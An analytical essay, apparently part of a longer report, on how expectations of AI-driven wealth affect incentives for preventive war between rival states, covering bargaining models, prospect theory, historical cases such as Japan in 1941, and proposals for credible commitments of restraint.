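An attack can destroy computers and buildings, but the rival's researchers would probably remember how to build its AI, and copies of its models might survive elsewhere. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor by bombing it in 1981, but Iraq then began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991.

The chance that the loser will recover also weakens the motive to fight in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model. Suppose there is an even chance that the loser recovers fully by the second period, so that the two sides again have to arm and share whatever wealth the war left. With very large growth, the most destruction they would tolerate falls from 38% to about 27%. If the chance of recovery is 90%, it falls to about 8%.

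For a state that faces permanent domination, an attack that delays the rival by five years provides only five more years of equality. With steady wealth, even odds and a discount rate of 3%, such an attack would be worthwhile only if it destroyed less than about 6% of everything. If the attack removed the threat for good, that limit would rise to a third.

Expected growth raises V, which makes removing a threat more valuable, but it makes merely postponing one even less valuable. If wealth becomes ten times larger after those five years, the years of equality contain less than 2% of the future's value, and the limit falls to about 0.8%. War would give the state an equal share only while wealth was low, and the state would still be dominated once wealth had grown.

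Delaying a rival's AI progress is worth more if the attacker can use the time to take the lead. Suppose a state is six months behind in AI and its attack sets the rival back by a year. The attacker would then be six months ahead. If the first country to reach some level of AI kept its advantage forever, that lead could be enough to secure the advantage. However, the rival would then be about to fall permanently behind, so it would have the same reason to attack. A short delay removes the threat only if the rival can't strike back before the new leader has made its lead permanent.

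### When power shifts slowly

Now-or-never arguments usually assume a sudden shift in power. In the earlier example, the rising state's chance of winning grew from 50% to 80% in ten steps of 3 points, which seemed safe because it could compensate the declining state at each step. Krainin (2015) found that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, though the war may come only after a delay.

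Ten small steps can together rule out a lasting peace if the declining state looks far enough ahead, because even the most generous payments over ten years then matter little to it compared with everything that follows. If war destroys a fifth of everything, this happens once δ exceeds about 0.994, which means discounting the future by only about 0.6% a year if each period is a year. At a δ of 0.9, the payments are enough to keep the peace.

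Growth can replace some of that patience if it comes early enough. If wealth jumps as soon as the shift begins, the rising state can use its larger income to compensate its rival during the shift, and at a δ of 0.9 the two sides can reach a settlement at any V. But if wealth stays at today's level until the shift is complete, no lasting peace is possible once V exceeds about 28. A slow shift in power is therefore most dangerous when people expect great wealth only at the end of it.

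The historical record is somewhat reassuring about slow economic shifts. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that the United States never saw Japan's and Germany's fast growth in the 1980s as a security threat. Both countries had chosen not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons. The article contrasts them with Iran, whose economy was not catching up with the American one but which could greatly change its position by building a nuclear bomb.

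Japan and West Germany were also American allies that depended on the United States for protection, so their growth is weaker evidence of how Washington would react to a rival's growth. China already has a powerful military and nuclear weapons. Its leaders could not offer the same reassurance just by letting AI enrich the country slowly, because they could turn more of that wealth into weapons at any time.

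## When an expected future makes falling behind feel like a loss

A country can grow richer and still lose ground to a rival. Levy notes in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that a state whose capabilities are increasing may still have a motive for preventive action if its adversary's are increasing faster. Leaders of such a state could see its future as a success or a defeat, depending on what they compare it with.

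The calculations so far assume that leaders care only about how much they end up with. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds instead that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. They usually dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and they often gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for a gain.

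### How people weigh losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these tendencies by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain amounts of money. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202.

The students avoided risk when they stood to gain but preferred it when they stood to lose. A 95% chance of winning $100 pays $95 on average, but the median student valued it at only $78. They thought a 95% chance of losing $100 was only as bad as losing $84 for certain, so they would rather gamble than accept a certain loss of $90.

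Tversky and Kahneman summarise the results in a formula that gives a gain of x a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. The 2.25 measures loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The exponent of 0.88 means that each further unit gained or lost matters slightly less than the one before. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

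The students received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman cite research in which people who played for real money made much the same choices, though the sums in such experiments are usually small.

### Comparing outcomes with what people expected

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes that people judge gains and losses against what they recently expected rather than what they have. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 would see the lower salary as a loss. Most experiments cannot show which comparison people make, because participants usually expect to keep what they have.

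In this model, the utility of an outcome c for a person with the reference point r is

m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

The first term, m(c), is the ordinary utility of the outcome. The function μ adds a feeling of gain or loss, and losses count for more than gains. Expectations can include several possibilities, so a person who expected either $0 or $100 would see $50 partly as a gain and partly as a loss. Reference points take time to adjust. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 is not coming will still feel its absence as a loss.

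### From a gain of 99 to a loss of 400

Suppose a state has wealth of 1 today and its leaders have come to expect AI to raise it to 500. If a rival takes the lead, the state will have only 100. That is a gain of 99 over today's wealth but a loss of 400 from what the leaders expected. At Tversky and Kahneman's ratio of 2.25, a loss of 400 feels as bad as a gain of 900 would feel good.

Suppose also that the rival will take the lead unless the state attacks, and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing this. The leaders count the deaths and destruction of war as a separate loss, equivalent to 150 units of wealth. The table weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and leaves out the exponent and the distorted probabilities.

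| Reference point | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's wealth (1) | 99 | −38.5 | Wait |
| Expected wealth (500) | −900 | −787.5 | Attack |

If leaders judge outcomes from today's position, the attack offers an extra gain of 200 on average, while the loss of 150 counts as 337.5. If they judge from the expected 500, preventing the rival's lead avoids a loss, so the benefit of attacking gets the same extra weight as the cost. They would then accept a cost of up to 200, compared with about 89 if they judged from today's position.

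A leader who gave losses no extra weight would also accept a cost of up to 200. In this example, expecting wealth removes a restraint that loss aversion would otherwise place on leaders, but does not make them reckless. The result also depends on leaders weighing the cost of war separately from later wealth, as people do with different kinds of goods in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. If they subtracted the cost from the wealth, they would attack with either reference point.

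Leaders may accept much worse odds when every option looks like a loss. Suppose that waiting brings 100 for certain, while an attack brings 500 if it succeeds and leaves the state at 1 if it fails. The attack needs about a 20% chance of success to bring more wealth on average than waiting. Under Tversky and Kahneman's full estimates, leaders who compared outcomes with today's wealth would require about a 17% chance, while leaders who had expected 500 would require only about 7%. Leaders who had expected 500 would therefore attack at a 10% chance, even though waiting offers about twice as much on average.

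The extra weight of 2.25 on losses doesn't affect this result, because every outcome short of 500 is a loss and gets the same weight. Most of the difference arises because people underrate a 90% chance of disaster when the alternative is a certain loss.

### Whether the effect survives at very large stakes

In these examples, each unit of wealth is almost equally valuable. Kőszegi and Rabin warn that for large losses, the ordinary diminishing returns to wealth are likely to counteract the willingness to gamble. With logarithmic utility, falling from 500 to 100 lowers utility by 1.6, while falling to 1 lowers it by 6.2. Ignoring the exponent and the distorted probabilities, the attack would then need about a 74% chance of success from either reference point.

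Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, reach a similar conclusion about very large personal gambles. In their calculations, expectations strongly affect how people view a gamble over $100 but hardly affect how they view an even chance of ending up with $500,000 or $1.5 million. A war over a country's whole future would involve far larger stakes, so expectations might matter little to a leader who cared only about living standards. They could matter more to a leader who valued rank or power, which growth does not make plentiful.

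### Evidence about expectations

When Kőszegi and Rabin wrote their second paper, researchers had relatively little evidence about what determines reference points. Some of it came from the television show *Deal or No Deal*, in which each contestant owns a suitcase containing an unknown prize. As contestants open other suitcases, they learn which prizes theirs cannot contain, and a "bank" repeatedly offers to buy it. Thierry Post and colleagues found that contestants who had received bad news in the last few rounds turned down better offers than other contestants did. They seem to have compared the offers with prizes they had recently hoped to win.

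Other evidence has more than one explanation. People often demand more to give up an object than they would have paid to get it. The economist John List found this among inexperienced collectors of sports cards, but the effect was much smaller, and not statistically significant, among experienced ones. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that experienced collectors expect to trade their cards away and so don't see a sale as a loss. But these collectors may also have learned from experience to ignore feelings of loss.

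Studies of New York taxi drivers found that those who earned more early in the day tended to stop work sooner, as if they had a target income. The researchers disagreed strongly about how common this was. Kőszegi and Rabin's model can explain the pattern if each driver's target is the amount the driver expected to earn that day. But they developed the model partly to explain these findings, so the findings are not an independent test of it.

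Economists later tested the idea directly in laboratory experiments. In one, people worked longer at a tedious counting task when they had a chance of receiving a larger fixed payment in place of their earnings. In another, people were less willing to swap a mug for a pen if they had expected to keep the mug. In 2016, Colin Camerer and other economists published repeats of both experiments with more participants. Neither effect reached the usual 5% level of statistical significance, though one came close. Expectations probably do influence people's reference points, but the evidence is too weak to quantify how much they would influence a government.

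### Declining states and disappointed rivals

In his 1987 article, Levy argues that states, like individuals, tend to give more weight to losses than to gains. He later adds that political leaders tend to take excessive risks to keep the positions they have, and often conclude in a crisis that all their options are bad. Under those conditions, a preventive war could appeal even to politicians who normally avoid gambling for distant benefits. But Levy notes that leaders' attitudes to risk are hard to measure, even in a single historical case.

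Trade disputes provide some evidence about governments. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examines 100 disputes that the United States started under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. American policymakers showed more resolve when trying to prevent a loss than when seeking a new gain. Officials risk little by being stubborn in a trade dispute, so this is weak evidence about whether they would risk a war.

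Loss aversion also affects Fearon's argument that two states can always find a settlement better than war, because that argument assumes leaders are not risk-seeking. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* puts Tversky and Kahneman's value function into Fearon's model and compares four types of reference point. A simple case shows why the choice of reference point matters. Two equally strong states dispute a prize of 100, and each had expected to get all of it, so any settlement gives at least one of them a loss of 50 or more. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the states would fight if war cost each of them less than about 8. If neither had expected any of the prize, they would settle however small the cost of war was.

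Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people's expectations are accurate, which rules out two rival countries both being sure of winning the whole prize. But forecasts about AI are uncertain enough that both could still be sure of it, and a fair division could then disappoint both.

### Copeland on expectations of future trade

Expectations can also lead to war without any special dislike of losses. Liberal theorists argue that trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it. Realists reply that dependence on trade makes a state vulnerable and may tempt it to seize the resources and markets it needs. As *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* explains, the political scientist Dale Copeland tries to reconcile these views in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that a dependent state will favour peace if it expects trade to continue, but may turn to war if it expects to be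 cut off.

McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, debate the argument with Copeland, who gives the example of a state that produces 100 units without trade. Trade raises its output to 110, and the state reorganises its economy around trade. If its partner then cuts off trade, output falls to 85, because the state now relies on goods it can no longer buy. It therefore has 25 units at stake, not just the 10 it gained.

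The political scientist Patrick Shea objects that the state could reorganise again and return to 100. Copeland answers that its rivals might have grown to between 115 and 130 by then, so it would still have fallen behind.

Copeland assumes that leaders are neutral towards risk and value the future as much as the present. In his theory, a bleak forecast makes war more attractive because it lowers the expected value of peace. His evidence therefore cannot confirm that leaders are loss-averse, but it suggests that expectations can matter more than current wealth. His theory would predict that a state that expects to keep buying advanced chips and AI services has less reason to fight than one that expects its rival to cut off its supply.

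### Japan in 1941

Copeland's most detailed case is Japan's decision to attack the United States. Japan depended on American oil. In July 1941, its troops occupied southern French Indochina, from which they could threaten the resource-rich colonies of Southeast Asia. The United States responded with an embargo that cut off 80% of the oil Japan needed (Record 2009, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*). The United States demanded that Japan withdraw from both Indochina and China before trade resumed.

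Japanese leaders believed their position would weaken with time. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and many of these leaders knew they had little chance of winning a long war. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had warned in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. But they saw peace as a choice between economic ruin and giving up the empire. They hoped a bloody campaign across the Pacific islands would exhaust the Americans' will to fight.

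This resembles the gamble in which waiting means a certain loss and attacking offers a small chance of avoiding it. Levy, too, cites it as a case of leaders facing decline who accepted great risk. But Copeland can explain it without loss aversion. Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy that year and moved decisively towards war only in late November, once its leaders saw that President Roosevelt would not relax the sanctions.

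Record gives pride a larger role and argues that no self-respecting Japanese leader could have accepted the American terms. Fordham, one of Copeland's critics, points to Japan's domestic politics, where assassinations helped produce leaders determined to keep the country a great power. Different leaders might have accepted the same decline. Shea asks why Japan attacked only after the embargo had begun if it went to war because it expected to lose trade.

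The Japanese case cannot show whether leaders judge losses against what they expected or what they already had. Japan was losing oil it already used and faced demands to leave territory it already held, so its leaders would have seen a loss against either reference point. A state that fell behind in AI might lose only gains it had expected, and nothing it had ever owned.

Copeland examined 40 cases of war or crisis between 1790 and 1991 and counted about 87% of them as support for his theory. Fordham replies that choosing cases this way leaves out pairs of states that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their crisis over Venezuela in 1895–96. The evidence shows that bleak expectations often came before conflict, but not how often states with such expectations avoided it.

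### Reasons for caution

Even leaders who already count on great wealth may see war as the main threat to it. Suppose again that they expect 500 and would get 100 if the rival led. A war that was certain to stop the rival from leading, but destroyed a fifth of the expected wealth, would mean a loss of 100. Waiting leaves them richer on average unless the chance of falling behind is above 25%. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates give almost the same threshold.

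Loss aversion also makes people more reluctant to give up peace when they expect it. A leader who thinks the country is secure will see deaths and ruined cities as losses, and will want a much larger prospective gain to justify them. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which could strengthen this caution. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a 5% chance of a disaster such as nuclear retaliation has a weight of about 11%.

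That caution may weaken if leaders come to expect war. Kőszegi and Rabin find in their second paper that people who already expect a risk are less averse to taking it. By mid-1941 Japanese leaders thought war with the United States was inevitable, and Record warns that such a belief easily becomes self-fulfilling.

Time could instead weaken the incentive to attack. A government that spent several years in second place might come to expect 100 instead of 500. It would then see an attack as a gamble for a gain and would have more reason to protect what it had. The danger is greatest just after sudden bad news, before leaders have lowered their expectations. Leaders who doubt the forecasts may never have expected 500, and would compare the future with their position today, as Drexler's argument for cooperation requires.

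Finally, results for individuals may not apply to governments. The advisers who could correct a leader's bias may share it, and a cabinet whose members owe their positions to promises of national greatness could be more willing to gamble than most citizens.

### What official language can show

American officials have described leadership in AI both as something the country has and as something it has yet to win. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, which implies that the country is already dominant and would lose something by falling behind. In July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which suggests that leadership is a gain nobody has yet secured.

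Politicians also use such language to justify spending, looser regulation or export limits, so it is weak evidence of how they privately judge the future. It is even weaker evidence that anyone would fight to avoid second place, because a government that calls losing unacceptable can respond by building more data centres instead.

Even if officials do not fully believe the message, repeating it for years may lead voters to expect their country to lead in AI. A president who accepted second place would then have to explain what looked to those voters like a defeat. Records of private discussions would be better evidence of what leaders themselves expect. Copeland relied on such records for his historical cases, but governments may not release the ones about AI for decades.

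## Whether a promise to share the future can be believed

The prospect of abundance gives the weaker side a reason to keep the peace only if it expects to receive some of the wealth. If it expects its rival to keep everything, it gives up no future wealth by disrupting the rival's growth. If the rival promises to share, the weaker side has to judge how likely the rival is to keep its word.

Suppose again that the odds today are even, war destroys a fifth of everything and δ is 0.9. The rising state hands over all of today's pie and promises half of every later one. If it breaks that promise, the declining state gets nothing more. Without growth, the declining state prefers peace if it thinks the promise has at least a 67% chance of being kept. With tenfold growth, the threshold rises to 79% because today's payment is a much smaller part of the total. A richer future therefore requires a somewhat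 more reliable promise, though it may also make promises less reliable.

### Promising not to dominate

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. A promise not to trample is narrower than a promise to share, since a country could survive and still miss most of the growth. But a promise to share growth is unlikely to satisfy a government that fears for its survival.

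Anyone can promise to share the future without meaning it, so something costly has to back the promise for it to be believed. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Could it restrain an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Lost reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the cost is large enough |
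| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them by keeping the promise | Assets left with a third party | Yes, if the cost is large enough |

Sunk costs can make a threat believable, because a state that cared little about an issue would not pay to mobilise its army over it, but they don't make a promise of restraint believable. An aggressive state would pay as readily as a restrained one, because it gains even more from avoiding a preventive war, after which it can dominate others. Once it is dominant, the money is gone whether or not it keeps its promise. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

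Breaking a public pledge carries some risk, but perhaps too little to make the pledge believable. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so made the country stronger. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises in their later dealings, but that would matter less to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest still expect a country to lose something by breaking its promise, because it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one.

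### How growth can shrink a penalty

A penalty has to be large enough to restrain the state after it becomes dominant, when it may also be far richer. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3% of America's yearly output today, but would be about 0.003% if output grew a thousandfold. Patell and Guest warn that sums which look very large now might seem trivial later, so the growth that a state promises to share can weaken the promise.

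The state's intentions may change as well. New leaders take office, and people who sincerely reject domination today may be tempted once they could achieve it. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of restraint is limited evidence of what someone would do with it.

An example based on the paper's formal appendix illustrates both problems. Suppose a leading state would gain 100 from dominating its rival but incur a penalty of 120 for doing so. Even an aggressive leader would keep its promise, so the rival would not need to know the leader's intentions. If growth raises the gain to 1,000 and the penalty stays at 120, an aggressive leader would break the promise.

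The rival now has to estimate how likely the leader is to be aggressive by then. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will attack if it sees more than a 20% chance of domination. If growth raises the loss from domination to 1,000 while the loss from war stays at 20, a chance above 2% is enough. The threshold would stay at 20% only if the loss from war grew in the same proportion.

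One remedy is a penalty that grows with the economy. Patell and Guest suggest adding to a deposit over time, or pledging things that AI could not make plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A penalty set as a share of national output would also keep pace with growth, but it would work only if someone could still collect it.

### Limits built into AI systems

A foreclosure guarantee removes the leader's option of dominating a rival, rather than just deterring the leader from using it. If the guarantee worked, the leader's later wealth and intentions would no longer matter. It could rely on AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks.

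AI developers already write model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. Patell and Guest propose that these specifications include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged in the UN Charter. Developers could do this now as a modest signal of good intentions, but it would not be a guarantee, because training does not reliably make models follow their specifications, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals.

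A rival would also need to know that the United States was not hiding other systems. Checking this might require inspectors to track large amounts of computing power across the country. Even a model that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that helped people build them, or help develop a successor without the same limits. Making the limits permanent could be dangerous too, since developers may need to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

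Hardware controls are further from use. Some researchers want to build "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" into AI chips, which could prevent the chips from running systems with particular abilities. In 2025 the designers estimated that these might take several more years to develop. Such controls might be harder to remove than a written rule, but they would not stop ordinary scientific research from leading to new weapons.

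### Checks inside the American government

Some institutional checks already exist, but presidents have found ways around them. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who uses force without congressional approval to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities" under this law. The Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

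Members of Congress introduced bills to revise or replace the law in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none passed. The 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no human troops and last much less than a week.

They also suggest giving Congress more information about covert action and secret weapons programmes, and appointing officials with a record of restraint. These steps need no new technology, but new rules for AI-derived weapons could make a rival fear that the United States expected to have such weapons soon. A stronger Congress would also not help if its members wanted dominance too.

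### Escrow and active shields

More ambitious proposals would place part of American power beyond the government's control. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, it could wait until then before breaking its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips in another country indefinitely, while American users run them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

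The deposit of chips would have to be large enough to restrain a much richer country, yet small enough for today's politicians to accept. Chips also become outdated, so the United States would have to keep adding new ones. A dominant state might try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time to prevent the host from destroying the chips.

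Active shields, which Drexler proposed in 1986, are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. They might, for instance, fire only after an enemy attacked. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and rivals would need to verify that the owner was not building unrestricted weapons as well. The owner might also try to set off the weapons by faking an attack. A missile that disabled itself over a rival's territory would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location.

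Electronic locks already prevent people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation, but they do not restrain the government that authorises their use. Active shields and escrow of this kind remain speculative, as does a third proposal, automatic degradation, which would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. A false alarm could be disastrous. The proposal has a partial precedent in the 2015 UN resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, under which sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

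AI agents might make promises more binding by carrying out agreed conditions automatically. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that states could use the same ability for extortion and brinkmanship, since it also makes threats more believable.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states cannot trust any rival with sole access to superintelligence, and that American assurances would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest reply that a rival may be unsure whether decisive dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would then use it to trample others. A promise to share the future only has to reduce the overall danger enough to make war unattractive.

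In the example with a limit of 20%, a rival that put each of the three probabilities at 50% would see a 12.5% chance of being trampled, and would not attack even without a promise. At 70% each, the chance would be 34%. A promise that lowered only the last probability to 40% would bring the chance just below 20%. If the rival expected to catch up eventually, the promise would have to hold only until then.

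These doubts may fade as AI progresses. If the first two probabilities rose to 95%, the rival would have to put the chance of hostile intentions below about 22%. The United States would then need a stronger promise just as its growing wealth made the old penalties less effective.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and therefore also wants the United States to hide, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure so that an attack would be unlikely to succeed. Hiding data centres could conflict with restraint, because it would make it harder for China to rule out a secret programme.

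A treaty that limited both countries would let each rely less on the other's goodwill. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes on development, which would not require the two governments to trust each other.

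### Sharing gains and power in advance

A leading state could start sharing before it became dominant. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches: sharing money, access to AI systems, or resources such as chips and data. It focuses mainly on poorer countries, but the same options could reassure a rival.

Money is flexible but easy to withhold. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would legally commit to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. They would commit before knowing whether they would ever earn that much, when the promise would cost them little. Governments have a poor record with similar promises. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid,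 and no court could make the others pay.

Access to AI services is even easier to withdraw. Chips are harder to take back once they are in another country, but they also strengthen the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could help people misuse AI or create more competitors who neglect safety. They expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, which is also when a rival would most need reassurance.

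The rising state may be able to prevent a war by sharing some of its capability. In the baseline example, its chance of winning goes from 50% to 80%, and the declining state attacks once expected growth is large enough. If the rising state shared enough capability to keep its later chance at 74%, the shift would be 24 points, below the 25-point threshold. The two sides could then settle at any level of growth, provided the rising state also shared what they saved by avoiding war. The share of later wealth it could secure by force would fall from 64% to about 59%, still well above the 40% it could expect from a war today.

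A joint programme could keep the two sides closer to equal from the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium. If both countries received the same models at the same time, neither would have to wait for the other to share them. But the host country could seize the laboratory, and either country could run a secret programme. The leading country might also fear giving up its advantage to a rival that would use the technology against it.

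Other countries could lose from an arrangement that satisfied the two leading ones. Tech Policy Press's *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that benefit-sharing is likely to reinforce the power that the United States and China already have. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses a broader proposal, a trust for all living people that would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI.

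### Commitments made in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, next in November, and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could reduce misunderstandings in a crisis, and regular talks might help each side notice changes in the other's intentions. But exchanging views on AI's benefits does not oblige either country to share those benefits.

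The same month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes it as a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. It could make AI safer, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government worried about American dominance. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can decide how far their own oversight extends. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) adds that no public authority will receive reports or impose sanctions, so a company that broke the commitment would risk little beyond its reputation.

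## The whole calculation worked through and compared with published assessments

A patient, risk-neutral state gains from war if Δ(1−loss) exceeds the loss, where the loss is the combined share of present wealth and future growth that the war destroys. Three cases show how the inputs combine, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for the United States and China.

In the first case, nuclear deterrence limits the power shift to 10 percentage points, and a war would destroy 30% of everything. By fighting, the state would keep 7% of later wealth that it would otherwise lose to its rival. Subtracting the 30% destroyed gives −0.23, so the state does much better with a settlement.

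In the second case, a rival is about to gain 40 points permanently, and a war would destroy only 5%. Fighting would prevent the rival from getting 38% of later wealth, and the result is +0.33.

In the third case, the same 40-point shift lasts only five periods. With a δ of 0.9, those periods account for about 41% of the value of all future periods, so the shift is equivalent to a permanent shift of roughly 16 points. The result is +0.05 if war destroys 10% of everything and −0.07 if it destroys 20%. It changes sign when war destroys about 14%.

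This third calculation is an approximation. It spreads a temporary shift evenly over the whole future and assumes that the two sides return to their old positions when the shift ends. It leaves out any permanent gains the rival might make during its lead and any war it might start to keep that lead.

The next table adds the growth multiple V. It assumes even odds today and compares fighting with the best credible peace, in multiples of today's pie.

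| Case | Share lost | Δ(1−loss) − loss | Gain from fighting, V = 1 | Gain from fighting, V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited shift, ruinous war | 30% | −0.23 | −2.7 | −21.4 |
| Large lasting shift, cheap war | 5% | +0.33 | +2.4 | +29.2 |
| Large shift for five periods | 10% | +0.05 | −0.1 | +3.7 |
| Large shift for five periods | 20% | −0.07 | −1.2 | −6.8 |

Growth changes the decision in only one row, which combines the temporary shift with a 10% loss. In that case, the rising state can prevent war by offering concessions from today's pie if V is 1, but not if V is above about 1.3. Leaders with logarithmic utility act as if V were 1, so they would settle even above that threshold.

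The table holds the share lost constant, but growth can change that share. A war that destroyed 30% of present assets and 2% of growth would destroy 30% of the total if there were no growth, but 4.8% if later wealth were ten times today's (V = 10). With a lasting shift of 40 points, that growth would raise the result from −0.02 to +0.33. If the war instead destroyed 5% of present assets and 30% of growth, the same growth would lower the result from +0.33 to +0.02.

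### Which input changes the answer most

An extra percentage point of loss always changes the result more than an extra point of power shift (Δ). In the second case, one more point of loss lowers the result by 1.4 points, while one more point of Δ raises it by 0.95. Some inputs could also plausibly vary more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from its value in the second case.

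| Change to the second case | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | +0.33 |
| The winner can seize only half of the loser's wealth | +0.14 |
| The shift lasts five periods | +0.11 |
| The shift is 10 points, not 40 | +0.05 |
| The shift lasts one period | −0.01 |
| War destroys 30%, not 5% | −0.02 |
| War destroys 60% | −0.44 |

The loss has the widest range, mainly because a conventional war might become nuclear. If a conventional war destroyed 5% of everything and a nuclear war 60%, a 43% chance of escalation would cancel the gain in the second case. A 17% chance would be enough for the shift that lasts five periods, and a 7% chance for a lasting shift of 10 points.

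When V is large, these inputs matter less than the rule's assumption that the rising state gives the declining state everything it saves by avoiding war. If the rising state keeps those savings, even the first case leads to war once V passes about 1.03. The declining state could expect 35% of later wealth from fighting now, but its rival would later offer only the 28% that the declining state could then win by force. The declining state would fight a ruinous war to avoid that permanent difference. The −0.23 in the first case therefore shows that a good settlement exists, but not whether the rival would offer it.

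### Why RAND expects war to be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash reach their judgment by identifying the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applying them to three scenarios, without a formula of this kind. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask about its political effects.

Expected growth is a reason for war in their analysis. The newsletter Import AI highlights their finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and lasting gains for whoever gets AGI first. That fits the second case, in which the shift is large and permanent. A low overall probability makes sense if leaders seldom hold all of these beliefs while also expecting a war to do them little damage.

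Most people would want policymakers to understand how much powerful AI could change the world, but Import AI concludes from the finding that this understanding might also give them more reason to attack. Keeping them uninformed would be dangerous too, because they would be unprepared when the technology arrived.

The calculation can also explain why Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to fight to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by 30 points. A state at parity, whose rival would go from 50% to 80%, fights only if V is above about 1.67. A state with a monopoly, whose rival would go from 10% to 40%, fights even without growth. The monopolist is likely to win today, so its rival has much less to offer it for keeping the peace than a rival at parity does.

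A monopolist might also expect to lose less in a war if AGI had already improved its weapons and defences. But its opponent would probably still have nuclear weapons, and a small chance of their use could outweigh both advantages.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more alarming forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner dominance. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would try for a monopoly, because its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

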